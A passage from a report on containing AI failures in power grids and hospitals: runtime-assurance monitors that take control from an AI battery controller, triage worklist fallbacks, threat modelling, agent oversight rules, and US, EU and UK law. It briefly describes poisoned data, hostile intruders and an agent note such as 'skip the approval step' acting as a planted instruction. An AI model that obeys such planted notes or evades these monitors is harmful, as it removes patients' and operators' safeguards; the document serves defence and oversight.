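Improving sensitivity hardly helps, because even 100% would add only one true alarm every 200 days. Improving specificity helps far more, but it would have to rise from 99% to about 99.99% for half the alarms to be real. Adding a second test, such as a chemical analysis of the transformer's oil, is often easier. If that test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, the two together give about 0.1 false alarms and 0.09 true ones a day, so nearly half are real.

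Independence is difficult to achieve because two models that read the same faulty temperature sensor will tend to be wrong together, as will two runs of one model on the same transformer on consecutive days. The utility also has to measure specificity on its own equipment, because a supplier's figure of 99% may come from newer transformers in a milder climate.

### When control is faster than people

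CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless there is a human in the loop, meaning a person who can review or stop what it does. Whether a person can do this depends on the speed of the task. An operator can study tomorrow's generation plan for an hour before approving it. Many power markets redispatch generators every five minutes, which leaves time for a quick check. But nobody has time to approve each action when automatic systems adjust some generators every few seconds, or when a protective relay can detect a short circuit and trip a breaker in about a tenth of a second.

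Fast disturbances are also becoming a larger problem for the grid. In May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, about large computing loads such as data centres. According to PJM (2026), which runs the grid across much of the eastern US, NERC had seen customers cut large loads, and power flows oscillate, within seconds, leaving "little or no room for real-time responses". The alert doesn't address AI as a controller, but an AI controller that made a comparable mistake would be just as hard to catch.

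One way to contain failures is to keep AI out of the grid's fastest jobs. Conventional relays already do most of these well, and the benefit of replacing them with a learned model is doubtful. Where AI does have to act quickly, an engineer can decide in advance the range within which it may act and what happens if it goes outside that range, and an automatic device can enforce both. CISA similarly suggests safety thresholds and alternative sensors for AI that alters control logic, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them".

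The human-in-the-loop requirement is therefore sensible for slow decisions but unworkable for fast ones. Even with slow decisions, an operator who only clicks "approve" adds little. Operators need time to think, a reading that doesn't come from the AI, and a manager who won't complain when they reject its recommendation. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration, or what they can see and hear.

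### A simple controller in reserve

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described the simplex architecture, which pairs a controller too complicated to verify with a simple one that performs less well but that engineers can prove safe. A monitor tracks the equipment and switches control to the simple controller before the complex one can cause harm. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller had a backup based on the older 747's. Engineers now call this general approach runtime assurance, and it suits AI because no one has to understand the model.

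Deciding when to switch is difficult, because the simple controller needs room to recover and so must take over before a limit is broken. Engineers first define the safe states, in which every limit holds. Within these they find a smaller recovery region, R, from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. Because switching takes a little time, τ, the monitor leaves the AI in charge only while every state the system could reach within τ, whatever the AI does, is inside R. The proof of safety relies on the simple controller, the monitor and the physics, and requires no assumptions about the AI.

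Consider a hypothetical 4-megawatt (MW) battery near the end of a rural power line. An AI system charges it when electricity is cheap and discharges it when prices are high. Discharging raises the local voltage, which must stay between 95% and 105% of normal. Engineers have established the following:

- Each megawatt of discharge raises the voltage by 1 percentage point.
- The battery can change its output by at most 0.5 MW per second.
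- Other causes, such as the sun coming out over nearby solar panels, can raise the voltage by up to 0.2 points per second.
- With the battery idle, the voltage never goes above 103%.
- The monitor needs up to two seconds to detect a problem and switch controllers.

In those two seconds the voltage could rise by 2 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 1.4 points. The monitor must therefore switch at 105 − 1.4 = 103.6%.

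One afternoon the voltage is 101.5% with the battery idle. A faulty update makes the AI misread the price and order full discharge, which would take the voltage to 105.5%. After about four seconds the battery is producing 2.1 MW and the voltage reaches 103.6%, so the monitor begins switching to the simple controller. By the time the switch is complete, output may have climbed to 3.1 MW and the voltage to 104.6%, or exactly 105% if the sun came out at the worst moment.

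The simple controller's only rule is to reduce output by 0.5 MW per second until the battery is idle. Even if the sun is still raising the voltage by 0.2 points per second, the voltage falls by at least 0.3 points per second overall. It stays within the limit, though the company loses some revenue. An engineer should then find out what happened before giving control back to the AI, which might otherwise make the same mistake a minute later.

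A complete design would treat the lower voltage limit in the same way, for a battery that charges too fast. Even then, there is a good deal that the method can't cover:

If an attacker or a broken sensor reports the voltage as 101% when it is really 106%, the monitor won't switch. A second sensor on a separate connection makes this less likely.

If a new solar farm raises the idle voltage to 106%, switching the battery to idle no longer solves the problem. The controller would have to charge the battery, which is impossible if it's already full. Engineers need to redo the calculation whenever the local grid changes, because its assumptions may be outdated.

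An AI can make bad decisions while staying within its limits. For example, it could empty the battery by four o'clock and leave nothing for the evening peak, even if the voltage stayed within range all day. Engineers could add a minimum charge, but they can only guard against harms they have thought of and can measure. Bad forecasts and misleading recommendations have no equivalent of voltage for engineers to monitor.

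If 500 such batteries receive the same faulty update and all switch together, the grid could lose as much as 1,500 MW within seconds, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, even though each battery is safe on its own line. Staggering updates and limiting how much capacity one model controls in a region would help.

Finally, the monitor and the simple controller should run on separate hardware from the AI, because an intruder who takes over a shared computer could switch off all three.

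### What manual operation requires

If conventional automation has also failed, the last fallback is people working by hand. The best-known example, which involved no AI, is the attack on Ukraine's grid on 23 December 2015. Hackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers, flooded a call centre with calls and corrupted the devices that carried commands to some substations, so the companies couldn't simply close the breakers again from the control room. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A 2016 analysis by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre found that the companies were still operating under constraints months later.

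Grid companies still have few ways to contain an intrusion short of shutting down the site. In the Internet Security Alliance's *Trusted AI for the Energy and Industrial Sector* (2026), Mike Woods of the equipment maker GE Vernova says the usual response to an intrusion in a control network is to shut the site down and then repair it. He wants tools that can isolate one compromised component and leave the rest running. Until such tools exist, a serious compromise of grid AI could well force operators to switch to manual operation.

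The Ukrainian recovery depended on breakers that a person could operate on site and on crews who knew how. Crews also need an up-to-date network diagram and a way to talk to the control room, both independent of the compromised system. Without these, two crews might energise the same line from both ends, or restore power to a line that someone is repairing.

AI can make a return to manual operation harder. Some utilities use software to estimate how much extra power a line can carry on a cool, windy day. If the software fails, operators must return to the line's ordinary rating, and they need enough spare capacity elsewhere to make up the difference. A system that coordinates 10,000 home batteries can't be run manually, because no crew could visit them all. Each battery needs a safe default, such as stopping discharge if it loses contact for five minutes, with a random delay so that they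 don't all stop together.

Staff may also be out of practice. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and a New York audit of utilities' AI use cited "growing dependency" as a risk, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

A drill can show whether a manual plan is realistic, and even a rough calculation helps. Suppose an attack disables 60 substations and the utility has 15 crews, each needing 45 minutes per substation including the drive. They can close all the breakers in four rounds, or three hours. But if remote readings remain unavailable, someone has to stay at each substation to read the meters and phone in the readings. That takes 60 people at a time, or 180 a day in eight-hour shifts, possibly for weeks.

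## What should be built into clinical AI before it reaches patients?

No instrument shows whether a diagnostic AI system has read a scan correctly, the way a monitor shows the voltage on a power line. Makers and hospitals therefore have to limit harm mainly through how they connect the AI, what they let it change, and what staff see when it stops. For example, if software that looks for bleeding on head scans stops, there is a simple fallback in which radiologists read the scans in order of arrival.

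### From the scanner to the worklist

Suppose a hospital does 60 head scans a day, and about three show a bleed. The scanner sends each scan to the image archive, and the scan then appears on the radiologist's worklist. The most important design decision is to send the AI a copy of each scan instead of placing the AI between the scanner and the archive. If the AI server crashes, the scan still reaches the radiologist.

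The US definition of triage software is based on this arrangement. According to the text on FindLaw, such software doesn't remove cases from the reading queue, and it runs in parallel with the standard of care, which remains the default for every case. In *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for ContaCT*, the FDA describes an early Viz.AI product as a "notification-only, parallel workflow tool". Some tools do even less, such as Lunit's chest X-ray software, which flags suspicious images without changing their order, according to a product summary from the consultancy Innolitics.

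The scanner or a gateway beside it can sign a digital fingerprint of each image file to protect the file on its way to the AI server. Many older scanners can't sign anything, so the gateway should sit close to them, on a part of the network that few other devices can reach. The signature should also cover the patient's identifier, because if two patients' results get swapped, both are wrong.

An authentic image can still be unsuitable, so before the model runs, an input check should confirm that the image is an adult's head scan, comes from a type of scanner on which the maker tested the model, and includes every slice. If the network drops eight of 32 slices and the bleed is in one of them, the model may give the scan a low score because it never received that slice. The maker needs to know which scans its model works on to design this check. A related requirement in the Federal Register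 (2020) is that makers of triage software describe its inputs, outputs and limitations in detail.

The model file needs its own signature, which the server checks whenever it loads the file. The hospital should also pin the version, so that the server runs one approved release and never fetches a newer one by itself. The pin has to cover settings as well as the model. A triage tool flags a scan when its score passes a threshold, and someone who raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 can make it miss bleeds without changing the model.

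A common accuracy figure, the AUC, wouldn't reveal that change. The FDA's description of prioritisation software refers to an AUC above 95%, which means that if you pick at random one scan with the condition and one without, the tool scores the first higher more than 95% of the time. The AUC measures ranking, so moving the threshold doesn't change it.

The AI's account should have only the access it needs, which here means reading incoming head scans and writing one field in the worklist. It does not need to delete images or open the rest of the patient record. The worklist should accept only a few values in that field, so an intruder who takes over the AI server can mis-sort the list but do little else.

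The intruder could still suppress every flag, but a daily count would catch this. If the tool normally raises about five flags a day, a day with none would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The count wouldn't catch a tool that misses 10% of bleeds instead of 5%, because that removes only about one flag a week.

For each scan, the log should record the image's fingerprint, the model version, the threshold, the score and what the worklist displayed. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends keeping such logs as part of the clinical record when the model's output informed a decision, and archiving every model version the hospital has used. Investigators can then rerun the same model on the same image and work out which patients an error affected.

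The off switch should be in the worklist so that, like the bypass for grid AI, it doesn't depend on the AI server. When someone uses it, the worklist ignores the AI's field and returns to listing scans in order of arrival, while the scanner and archive keep working. The council wants several people to authorise high-impact uses of such a switch. That makes sense for an agent halfway through changing records, but turning off a triage tool only restores the ordinary way of working. It would be safer to let one radiologist turn the tool off at 3 a.m. and require two people to turn it back on. Before the tool goes live, someone should unplug the AI server and confirm that scans still reach the list.

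The same test matters if the model runs in the cloud. Guidance from the standards body AAMI (2026) covers which functions of a medical device may depend on a cloud connection. A wearable defibrillator can't rely on the cloud to detect a heart attack, because a lost connection could seriously harm the patient, but it can use the cloud to analyse old heart recordings. Triage can probably use the cloud too, as long as the worklist works without it. Version pinning is weaker in the cloud, because providers often change their systems in ways the device maker doesn't control.

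### What radiologists see when the tool stops

Designers have to choose whether a tool gives a clear sign when it stops working or fails quietly. Quiet failure spares busy staff an interruption, and it is acceptable when nobody's decision depends on the software, as with a program that counts scans for a monthly report. It is dangerous in triage, because radiologists may learn to treat an unflagged scan as less urgent, or even as normal. If the tool stops at 2 a.m., a list that displays only flags will show no difference between a 1 a.m. scan in which the tool found nothing and a 3 a.m. scan that it never examined.

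Sorting the worklist by AI score can make this worse. Suppose 12 scans are waiting, a radiologist takes ten minutes to read each, and the AI has rejected the earliest one because it came from a new scanner. If the worklist treats a missing score as zero, that scan goes to the bottom. The patient then waits 110 minutes, or longer if more scans arrive, whereas without the AI the radiologist would have read that scan first.

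A safer worklist would distinguish four situations:

| Situation | What the worklist displays | Position of the scan |
|---|---|---|
| The tool suspects a bleed | A flag | Top of the list |
| The tool ran and raised no flag | "Assessed, no flag", in a neutral colour | Order of arrival |
| The tool rejected the scan, or gave no answer within five minutes | "Not assessed", with the reason | Order of arrival |
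| The tool is down or switched off | A banner with the time of the last assessment, and "not assessed" on each new scan | Order of arrival |

Even "assessed, no flag" shouldn't look like an all-clear. A tool that catches 95% of bleeds will miss about one a week at this hospital, and the missed scan will carry that label. A green tick would encourage the radiologist to leave it until last.

The worklist needs the five-minute timer because software can't report a failure after it has crashed. A stronger check is to send a stored scan with a known bleed through the whole chain every hour, clearly labelled as a test, and raise an alarm if no flag comes back. This tests the network, model and worklist together, although one easy case won't reveal drift.

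Staff will start to ignore a banner that appears for every 30-second interruption. The hospital might label individual scans immediately, but show the banner and call the emergency department only for outages of more than ten minutes.

Makers face a similar choice when a patient moves and blurs the scan. The tool can visibly reject the scan, or it can guess without users being able to tell. Makers have a commercial reason to prefer guessing, since a tool that rejects one scan in five looks less useful. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the rejection rate is reported with it.

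### Threat modelling

Threat modelling is a structured way to find weak points before an attacker does. The team draws the data's path and marks where it passes between systems or organisations. At each of these points, they ask what an attacker could change, who has the access to do it and what would happen to a patient. They then choose controls and record the remaining risk.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers hospitals a template with eight threats to rate by likelihood and impact, including poisoned training data, altered images and theft of the model. Three others, direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and unauthorised clinical actions, hardly apply to the bleed detector. The template has no row for ransomware that locks the server or for an insider who changes the threshold, though both seem more likely than an altered scan. Because so little is known about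 real attacks, the likelihood ratings will be partly guesswork, so ranking threats by possible harm to patients is more reliable.

According to AHA's *H-ISAC TLP White Announcement Fall America Summit FDA Town Hall Recap* (2025), the FDA said common deficiencies in device makers' submissions include inadequate threat modelling, weak penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and too little detail about security architecture.

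The FDA recommends that makers use measures including fingerprints on training data, input verification and continuous monitoring of the model's performance, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. In March 2026, AAMI (2026) announced that the FDA had formally recognised CR515, AAMI's short report on security threats to machine-learning devices, from data collection to maintenance. AAMI chose a short report over a full standard because the threats were developing so quickly.

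The Health Sector Coordinating Council promised more detailed secure-by-design guidance for AI-enabled medical devices in its *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025), as part of a series due by the end of March 2026. It planned to include a classification of AI security risks and separate briefs for developers, product managers and security teams. The guide doesn't appear to have come out by early December 2026.

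The council has released other parts of the series, including a guide to third-party AI in April and the governance guide in June. TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance confronts AI cyber risk, champions governance* reported in June that more parts would follow in the coming months. For now, makers can combine CR515 with the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Medical Technology and Health IT Joint Security Plan v2* (2024), a secure development framework that isn't specific to AI.

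### Updates and change control plans

A secure update uses the same signatures as the original installation. The server also keeps the previous version ready so that staff can restore it within minutes.

Hospitals also have to know which devices they own. Symposium slides from March 2026 by ACCE (2026), an association of clinical engineers, describe the experience of RUSH, a US health system with three hospitals. About three years earlier, RUSH was tracking 5,800 connected medical devices and knew that many more were missing from its records. Linking its security tools improved device visibility by 60%. AI complicates these inventories because an automatic update can add an AI feature to equipment the hospital already owns. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that this can happen without a purchase that would prompt a review.

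A **predetermined change control plan** is an advance agreement between a maker and the regulator on how the maker may change a model. In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker does not have to apply again to release a change that fits the plan and passes the tests. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

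For the bleed detector, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners but not an extension to children or skull fractures. The retrained model would have to match the old one's overall sensitivity on scans never used for training, and lose no more than two percentage points in any age group. These limits only work with enough test cases. If an age group has 40 bleeds, one extra miss lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and blocks the update. With 400 bleeds, the model could miss eight more and still pass. The developers should also add fresh scans to the test set periodically, or they may choose models that happen to suit the old scans.

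Such a plan suits gradual improvement, but it doesn't show that the new version works on a particular hospital's scanners and patients. The council advises hospitals to ask whether a device has an authorised plan and what it covers. The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetimes has been a draft since January 2025, and the agency now aims to finalise it in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

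Security patches are harder to schedule because they may be urgent, while a proper check of clinical accuracy is slow. At three bleeds a day, the hospital needs about five weeks to collect 100 cases. If the updated tool catches 95 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. The hospital would have left a known vulnerability unpatched for more than a month and still couldn't rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

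Most patches don't need this test. If a patch fixes the operating system and leaves the model file's fingerprint unchanged, the tool's results shouldn't change. To check, the hospital can run 500 archived scans through the old and new installations overnight and compare each scan's scores. Tiny rounding differences may be harmless, but any scan that gains or loses a flag is a reason to stop the update. The comparison is quick because it needs no new patients or confirmed diagnoses. It requires the maker to keep the model separate from the software around it, so that a patch can change one without the other.

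The council likewise recommends stricter approval for retrained models than for routine patches. For higher-risk systems, it suggests a trial in shadow mode, in which the new version runs on live cases but doesn't influence care. It is still unsettled how quickly hospitals and makers should each act. In March 2026, one of the council's task groups was working out what they should expect of each other on patching.

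Security fixes are hardest to handle when they change the model itself, for instance after a maker discovers poisoned training data. The hospital can keep the suspect model, install a replacement after a hurried test, or switch the tool off while it tests the replacement properly. For triage, switching off is usually best because the hospital can already work without the tool, though some patients with bleeds will wait longer. For software that adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes, switching off could be more dangerous than the flaw. Disconnecting the pump from the network during testing may be safer, if the pump can work offline.

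### Autonomy levels and rules for agents

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide sorts clinical AI into five levels of autonomy so hospitals can match human oversight to the risk. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Level | Division of work | Example with head scans |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Assisted | AI supports a person who keeps full control | Measures a bleed that the radiologist has outlined |
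| 2: Augmented | AI does a complex task and a person validates the output | Flags a suspected bleed |
| 3: Partial autonomy | AI makes decisions within set limits while a person supervises | Reorders the worklist by itself |
| 4: High autonomy | AI acts alone and passes on only exceptional cases | Reports clear scans and sends the doubtful ones to a radiologist |
| 5: Full autonomy | AI works without human oversight, which is still theoretical in clinical care | Reports every scan |

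The boundaries between the levels are not always clear. A model could be at level 2 if it only adds a flag, but arguably at level 3 if it also reorders the list, because the order changes before anyone checks it. The levels also differ from the FDA's approach. The council notes that the FDA considers specific risks of automation, such as staff relying too heavily on the output or losing the skill to work without it.

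Nor do the levels capture what a system is able to do. According to the council, a level 2 system that can use other software may be more dangerous than a level 3 system that can't. Suppose an agent reads radiology reports and arranges follow-up scans. If it misreads a report, it may have cancelled an appointment and messaged the patient before anyone notices. The council has six rules for such agents:

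- The agent gets only the tools, data and permissions that its task requires.
- A person approves consequential actions, such as changing a record, ordering a test or contacting a patient.
- A tamper-resistant log records each action, the data involved and the person who authorised the agent to operate.
- Staff can stop the agent partway through a task, and they test this at least once a year.
- The hospital checks how its agents behave together, so that an agent with limited access can't borrow the wider access of another.
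- The agent can't change its own instructions, tools or settings without human approval.

The rules are stricter for riskier agents. For agents that directly affect patients, a person must approve each consequential action. For medium-risk agents, the hospital may approve routine actions in advance and review them periodically. The rules are voluntary and based on expert judgement, not on trials comparing hospitals that do and don't follow them.

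A containment test has to cover more than whether the agent stops. The council wants staff to be able to interrupt a sequence of actions, hold the remaining ones for review and preserve the agent's state for investigators, without harming patients. If someone halts the scheduling agent after it cancels a patient's old scan appointment but before it books the new one, the patient is left with no scan. The test should therefore include finding half-finished tasks and having a person complete or reverse them.

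Testing containment once a year is also a low minimum, given how quickly agents can act. The council recommends simulated attacks on high-risk AI after every major model update, and repeating the containment test then would be sensible too.

To stop an agent from modifying itself, the hospital can store its instructions and permissions where the agent's account can't write to them. Notes that the agent leaves for its next session are a less obvious risk. A note such as "skip the approval step for routine scans" may work like a new instruction, whether the agent wrote it by mistake or copied it from a malicious letter. The council suggests isolating sessions from one another and deleting the agent's stored data when each session ends. If an agent needs to remember something, such as a patient's preferred clinic, it could save it in a fixed field that can't hold instructions.

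## Which of these requirements are law?

Most of the design measures described so far are voluntary, including CISA's guidance on AI in OT and the Health Sector Coordinating Council's rules for agents. The legally binding requirements mostly concern ordinary cybersecurity. They apply to AI because it is software, and few address models that give wrong answers. The main rules for grids and hospitals as of early December 2026 are listed below.

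| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do or show | Fallback | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | Makers applying to sell connected medical devices | Plan for vulnerabilities, issue patches, list software components | Not required | In force since March 2023 |
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Health care providers, insurers and contractors with electronic patient data | Protect the data and plan for emergencies | Required for the data, not for diagnosis | In force, with a revision delayed |
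| NERC security standards (US) | Owners and operators of the bulk grid | Keep auditable records of access, patches and changes | Recovery plans for the more important systems | In force |
| Federal incident reporting (US) | Many infrastructure organisations | Report serious incidents and ransom payments | Not required | Awaiting a final rule |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (EU) | Providers and, to a lesser extent, users | Show accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | One permitted way to achieve robustness | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
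| NIS2 (EU) | Mainly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Manage security risks and report incidents | Business continuity measures | In force through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected hardware, but not medical devices | Design securely and fix vulnerabilities | Essential functions should survive an incident | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |
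| NIS Regulations 2018 (UK) | Large operators of essential services | Take proportionate security measures and report incidents | Continuity of the service | In force, with a bill in Parliament to extend them |

### Medical devices and patient data in the United States

Congress added section 524B to the food and drug law in December 2022, as Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) explains. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Most AI that reads scans qualifies. A maker applying to sell such a device must give the FDA a list of its software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale. The maker must also have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and it must issue patches. Routine patches can follow a regular schedule, but a critical flaw that could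 cause uncontrolled risk needs one as soon as possible.

Section 524B's requirements take effect when a maker applies to sell a device, so a device that the FDA cleared in 2021 isn't covered until its maker applies to sell a changed version. The required component list covers software and doesn't have to include where the training data came from. The section also doesn't require anyone to be able to work without the device.

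The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how to comply. It was issued on 3 February and replaced a version only seven months old. Its recommendations are nonbinding, but the FDA also decides whether a device can go on sale, so a maker that prefers another method has to persuade the agency's reviewers that it works. Makers can also face fraud claims if they sell insecure products to the government. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle such claims.

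Hospitals have their own duty under the HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic patient data. Its contingency-plan standard requires a data backup plan, a disaster recovery plan and a plan for operating in emergency mode. The emergency plan only has to keep running the critical processes that protect the security of patient data. A hospital could therefore comply by arranging to restore its scans and control who sees them, without deciding who will read the scans while the AI is off. Testing the plans is "addressable", which means a hospital can document why testing is unreasonable in its case and use a suitable alternative.

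In January 2025 the US health department proposed to remove most of that flexibility. The proposal would also require hospitals to have written procedures for restoring certain systems within 72 hours. The department now lists the revision as a "long-term action" and has moved the projected date from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). The existing rule applies in the meantime. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that the new date is a planning estimate, not a deadline.

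Medicare's conditions for hospitals come closer to requiring a clinical fallback. Hospitals must have an emergency plan for all kinds of hazards and run exercises twice a year, though the conditions don't specifically address AI.

### The American grid and incident reporting

NERC's security standards become binding once the federal energy regulator approves them, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards cover the bulk grid, meaning large generators and high-voltage lines, but not local distribution, so they would not apply to the 4 MW battery on a rural line in the earlier example.

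A piece of equipment generally falls under the standards if its loss or misuse would affect the reliable operation of the bulk grid within 15 minutes. Operators then sort their systems into high, medium and low impact. For the higher-impact systems, they must control network access, check for new security patches at least every 35 days, and authorise and record software changes. They must also keep recovery plans and test them at least every 15 months. A separate NERC standard requires the main control centres to have a backup that can take over within two hours.

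None of these requirements were written with AI models in mind. An operator has to record a new software version, but it is less clear whether a retrained model counts as one. A recovery plan is meant to get the system running again, so it may restore a faulty model along with everything else.

Federal incident reporting is still mostly voluntary for private companies. Congress passed a reporting law, CIRCIA, in March 2022, but the duty takes effect only when CISA completes a detailed rule. The proposed version would give organisations 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) quotes an estimate that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, including hospitals. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's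 *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Some sector rules already require reporting, such as NERC's for certain attacks and HIPAA's for breaches of patient data.

Even then, the rule probably wouldn't cover many silent failures. A reportable incident has to jeopardise information or a system "without lawful authority", which doesn't obviously describe model drift or an honest mistake in an update. A hospital that can't tell whether its model has drifted or someone has poisoned it won't know whether the 72-hour reporting period has started.

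The White House also issued an executive order on AI in 2026. In *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation*, Orton (2026) considers how it could reshape funding and security standards for essential services. An executive order directs federal agencies, so it imposes requirements on a hospital or a private utility only if an agency uses its existing powers to do so, for example by writing a rule or attaching conditions to a grant.

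### When AI is high-risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most direct requirements for AI in either sector, but they cover only "high-risk" systems and do not apply yet. A system can be classified as high-risk in two ways.

The first route to high-risk status covers certain uses, including safety components in the supply of electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that these components are included because a failure could endanger lives and disrupt society and the economy. Its example is AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The second route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Under EU device law, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment, so most diagnostic AI is high-risk by this route.

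The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the term "safety component". A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance unrelated to safety doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception leaves much about grid software open to dispute. The Commission's guidelines, which include worked examples, were still in draft in September 2026.

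Article 15, which the amendments left unchanged, requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The provider may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is optional. For cybersecurity, the article requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and manipulated inputs. No other rule in the table names these attacks.

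The amendments also delayed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems that are high-risk because of their use must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

A maker that sells the first unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies that first unit as the deciding factor. Makers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns, including ones that would improve security. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

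### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2, another EU law, covers security more generally. It is a directive, so each country writes its own version, and many missed the October 2024 deadline. It applies mainly to medium and large organisations, including electricity companies and hospitals. They must protect against all hazards with proportionate measures, including backups, disaster recovery and checks on suppliers. They must also send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. NIS2 sets no accuracy test for AI models, and a hospital could comply with a general continuity plan that never mentions AI.

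The Cyber Resilience Act is the closest to a secure-by-design law. Makers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, then provide security updates. They have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own law. It also excludes software that a utility writes for its own use and many services that run entirely in the cloud.

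Under one of the 2026 simplifications, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will also count as meeting the AI Act's. A maker of grid software can use this to avoid proving the same thing twice, but a maker of diagnostic AI can't, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes its product.

### The UK's unfinished bill

The UK still relies on its NIS Regulations of 2018, which require large operators of essential services to manage security risks and keep those services running. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them. The government introduced it in November 2025, and it had reached its final stages in the House of Lords by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. It was not yet law in late November, when MPs debated the Lords' changes.

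The bill would extend regulation to many IT service providers and data centres, and let regulators designate critical suppliers. It would also cover companies that remotely control at least 300 MW of consumer appliances, as Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* explains. That threshold is high, equivalent to 60,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each.

A late addition would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, in *Cyber security*, argues that this is too weak, because companies that never monitored their agents had no oversight to lose, and reporting near misses would remain voluntary. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. The government plans to add detail through secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance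 protections against AI cyber threats*.

On 3 December 2026 the government also announced that it would ban hospitals, power stations and other critical organisations from paying ransoms. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports that some of the 38 specialists at a 2025 workshop doubted the ban would reduce attacks much, because most attackers don't single out the UK. Under the ban, a hospital could not legally pay to end an attack, so it would depend more heavily on its backups and its fallback.

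### A load forecaster and a stroke detector

Suppose a utility uses AI to forecast tomorrow's demand, and an operator uses the forecast to decide which power stations to schedule. The weather feed fails without triggering an alert, and the forecast for a 10,000 MW peak comes out 4% too low, leaving the plan 400 MW short.

In the United States, the forecaster probably falls outside NERC's security standards, because a bad forecast for tomorrow doesn't affect the grid within 15 minutes. The standards could apply if the utility installs the forecaster inside a protected control network or lets it adjust power stations in real time.

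In the EU, whether the forecaster is high-risk depends on whether it is a safety component. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the draft guidelines as "a narrow gateway", with several conditions that a system must meet together. A tool for scheduling power stations cheaply looks more like performance optimisation than safety, but a shortage can cause a blackout, and blackouts endanger people. The forecaster is probably not high-risk as long as an operator checks it and reserve power stations can cover its errors. The case for exempting AI that decides which districts to disconnect in a shortage would be much weaker.

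The stroke detector is software that checks head scans and alerts a specialist to a suspected stroke. Its maker has to show the FDA that it is accurate and also comply with section 524B. In Europe, it already needs an independent assessment under device law and will have to meet the AI Act's requirements from August 2028. That date is somewhat uncertain because the Act separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and those systems have the earlier deadline. The amendments settle which assessment procedure applies when a product fits both categories, but are less clear about which deadline applies.

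Device makers also don't know exactly what they will have to prove. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because other product laws already give equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main set of rules for medical AI, according to Mondaq.

| Does the law require... | Load forecaster that only advises | Stroke detector |
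|---|---|---|
| proof of accuracy before use? | Probably not | Yes, from the maker |
| checks for drift? | Probably not | Makers must monitor devices after sale in the EU; US duties depend more on the device |
| a fallback for this particular task? | No, although grid operators must hold reserves | No, although hospitals need general emergency or continuity plans |
| a report of a silent failure? | Usually only if it disrupts supply or involves an attack | Yes, if someone links it to a death or serious injury |

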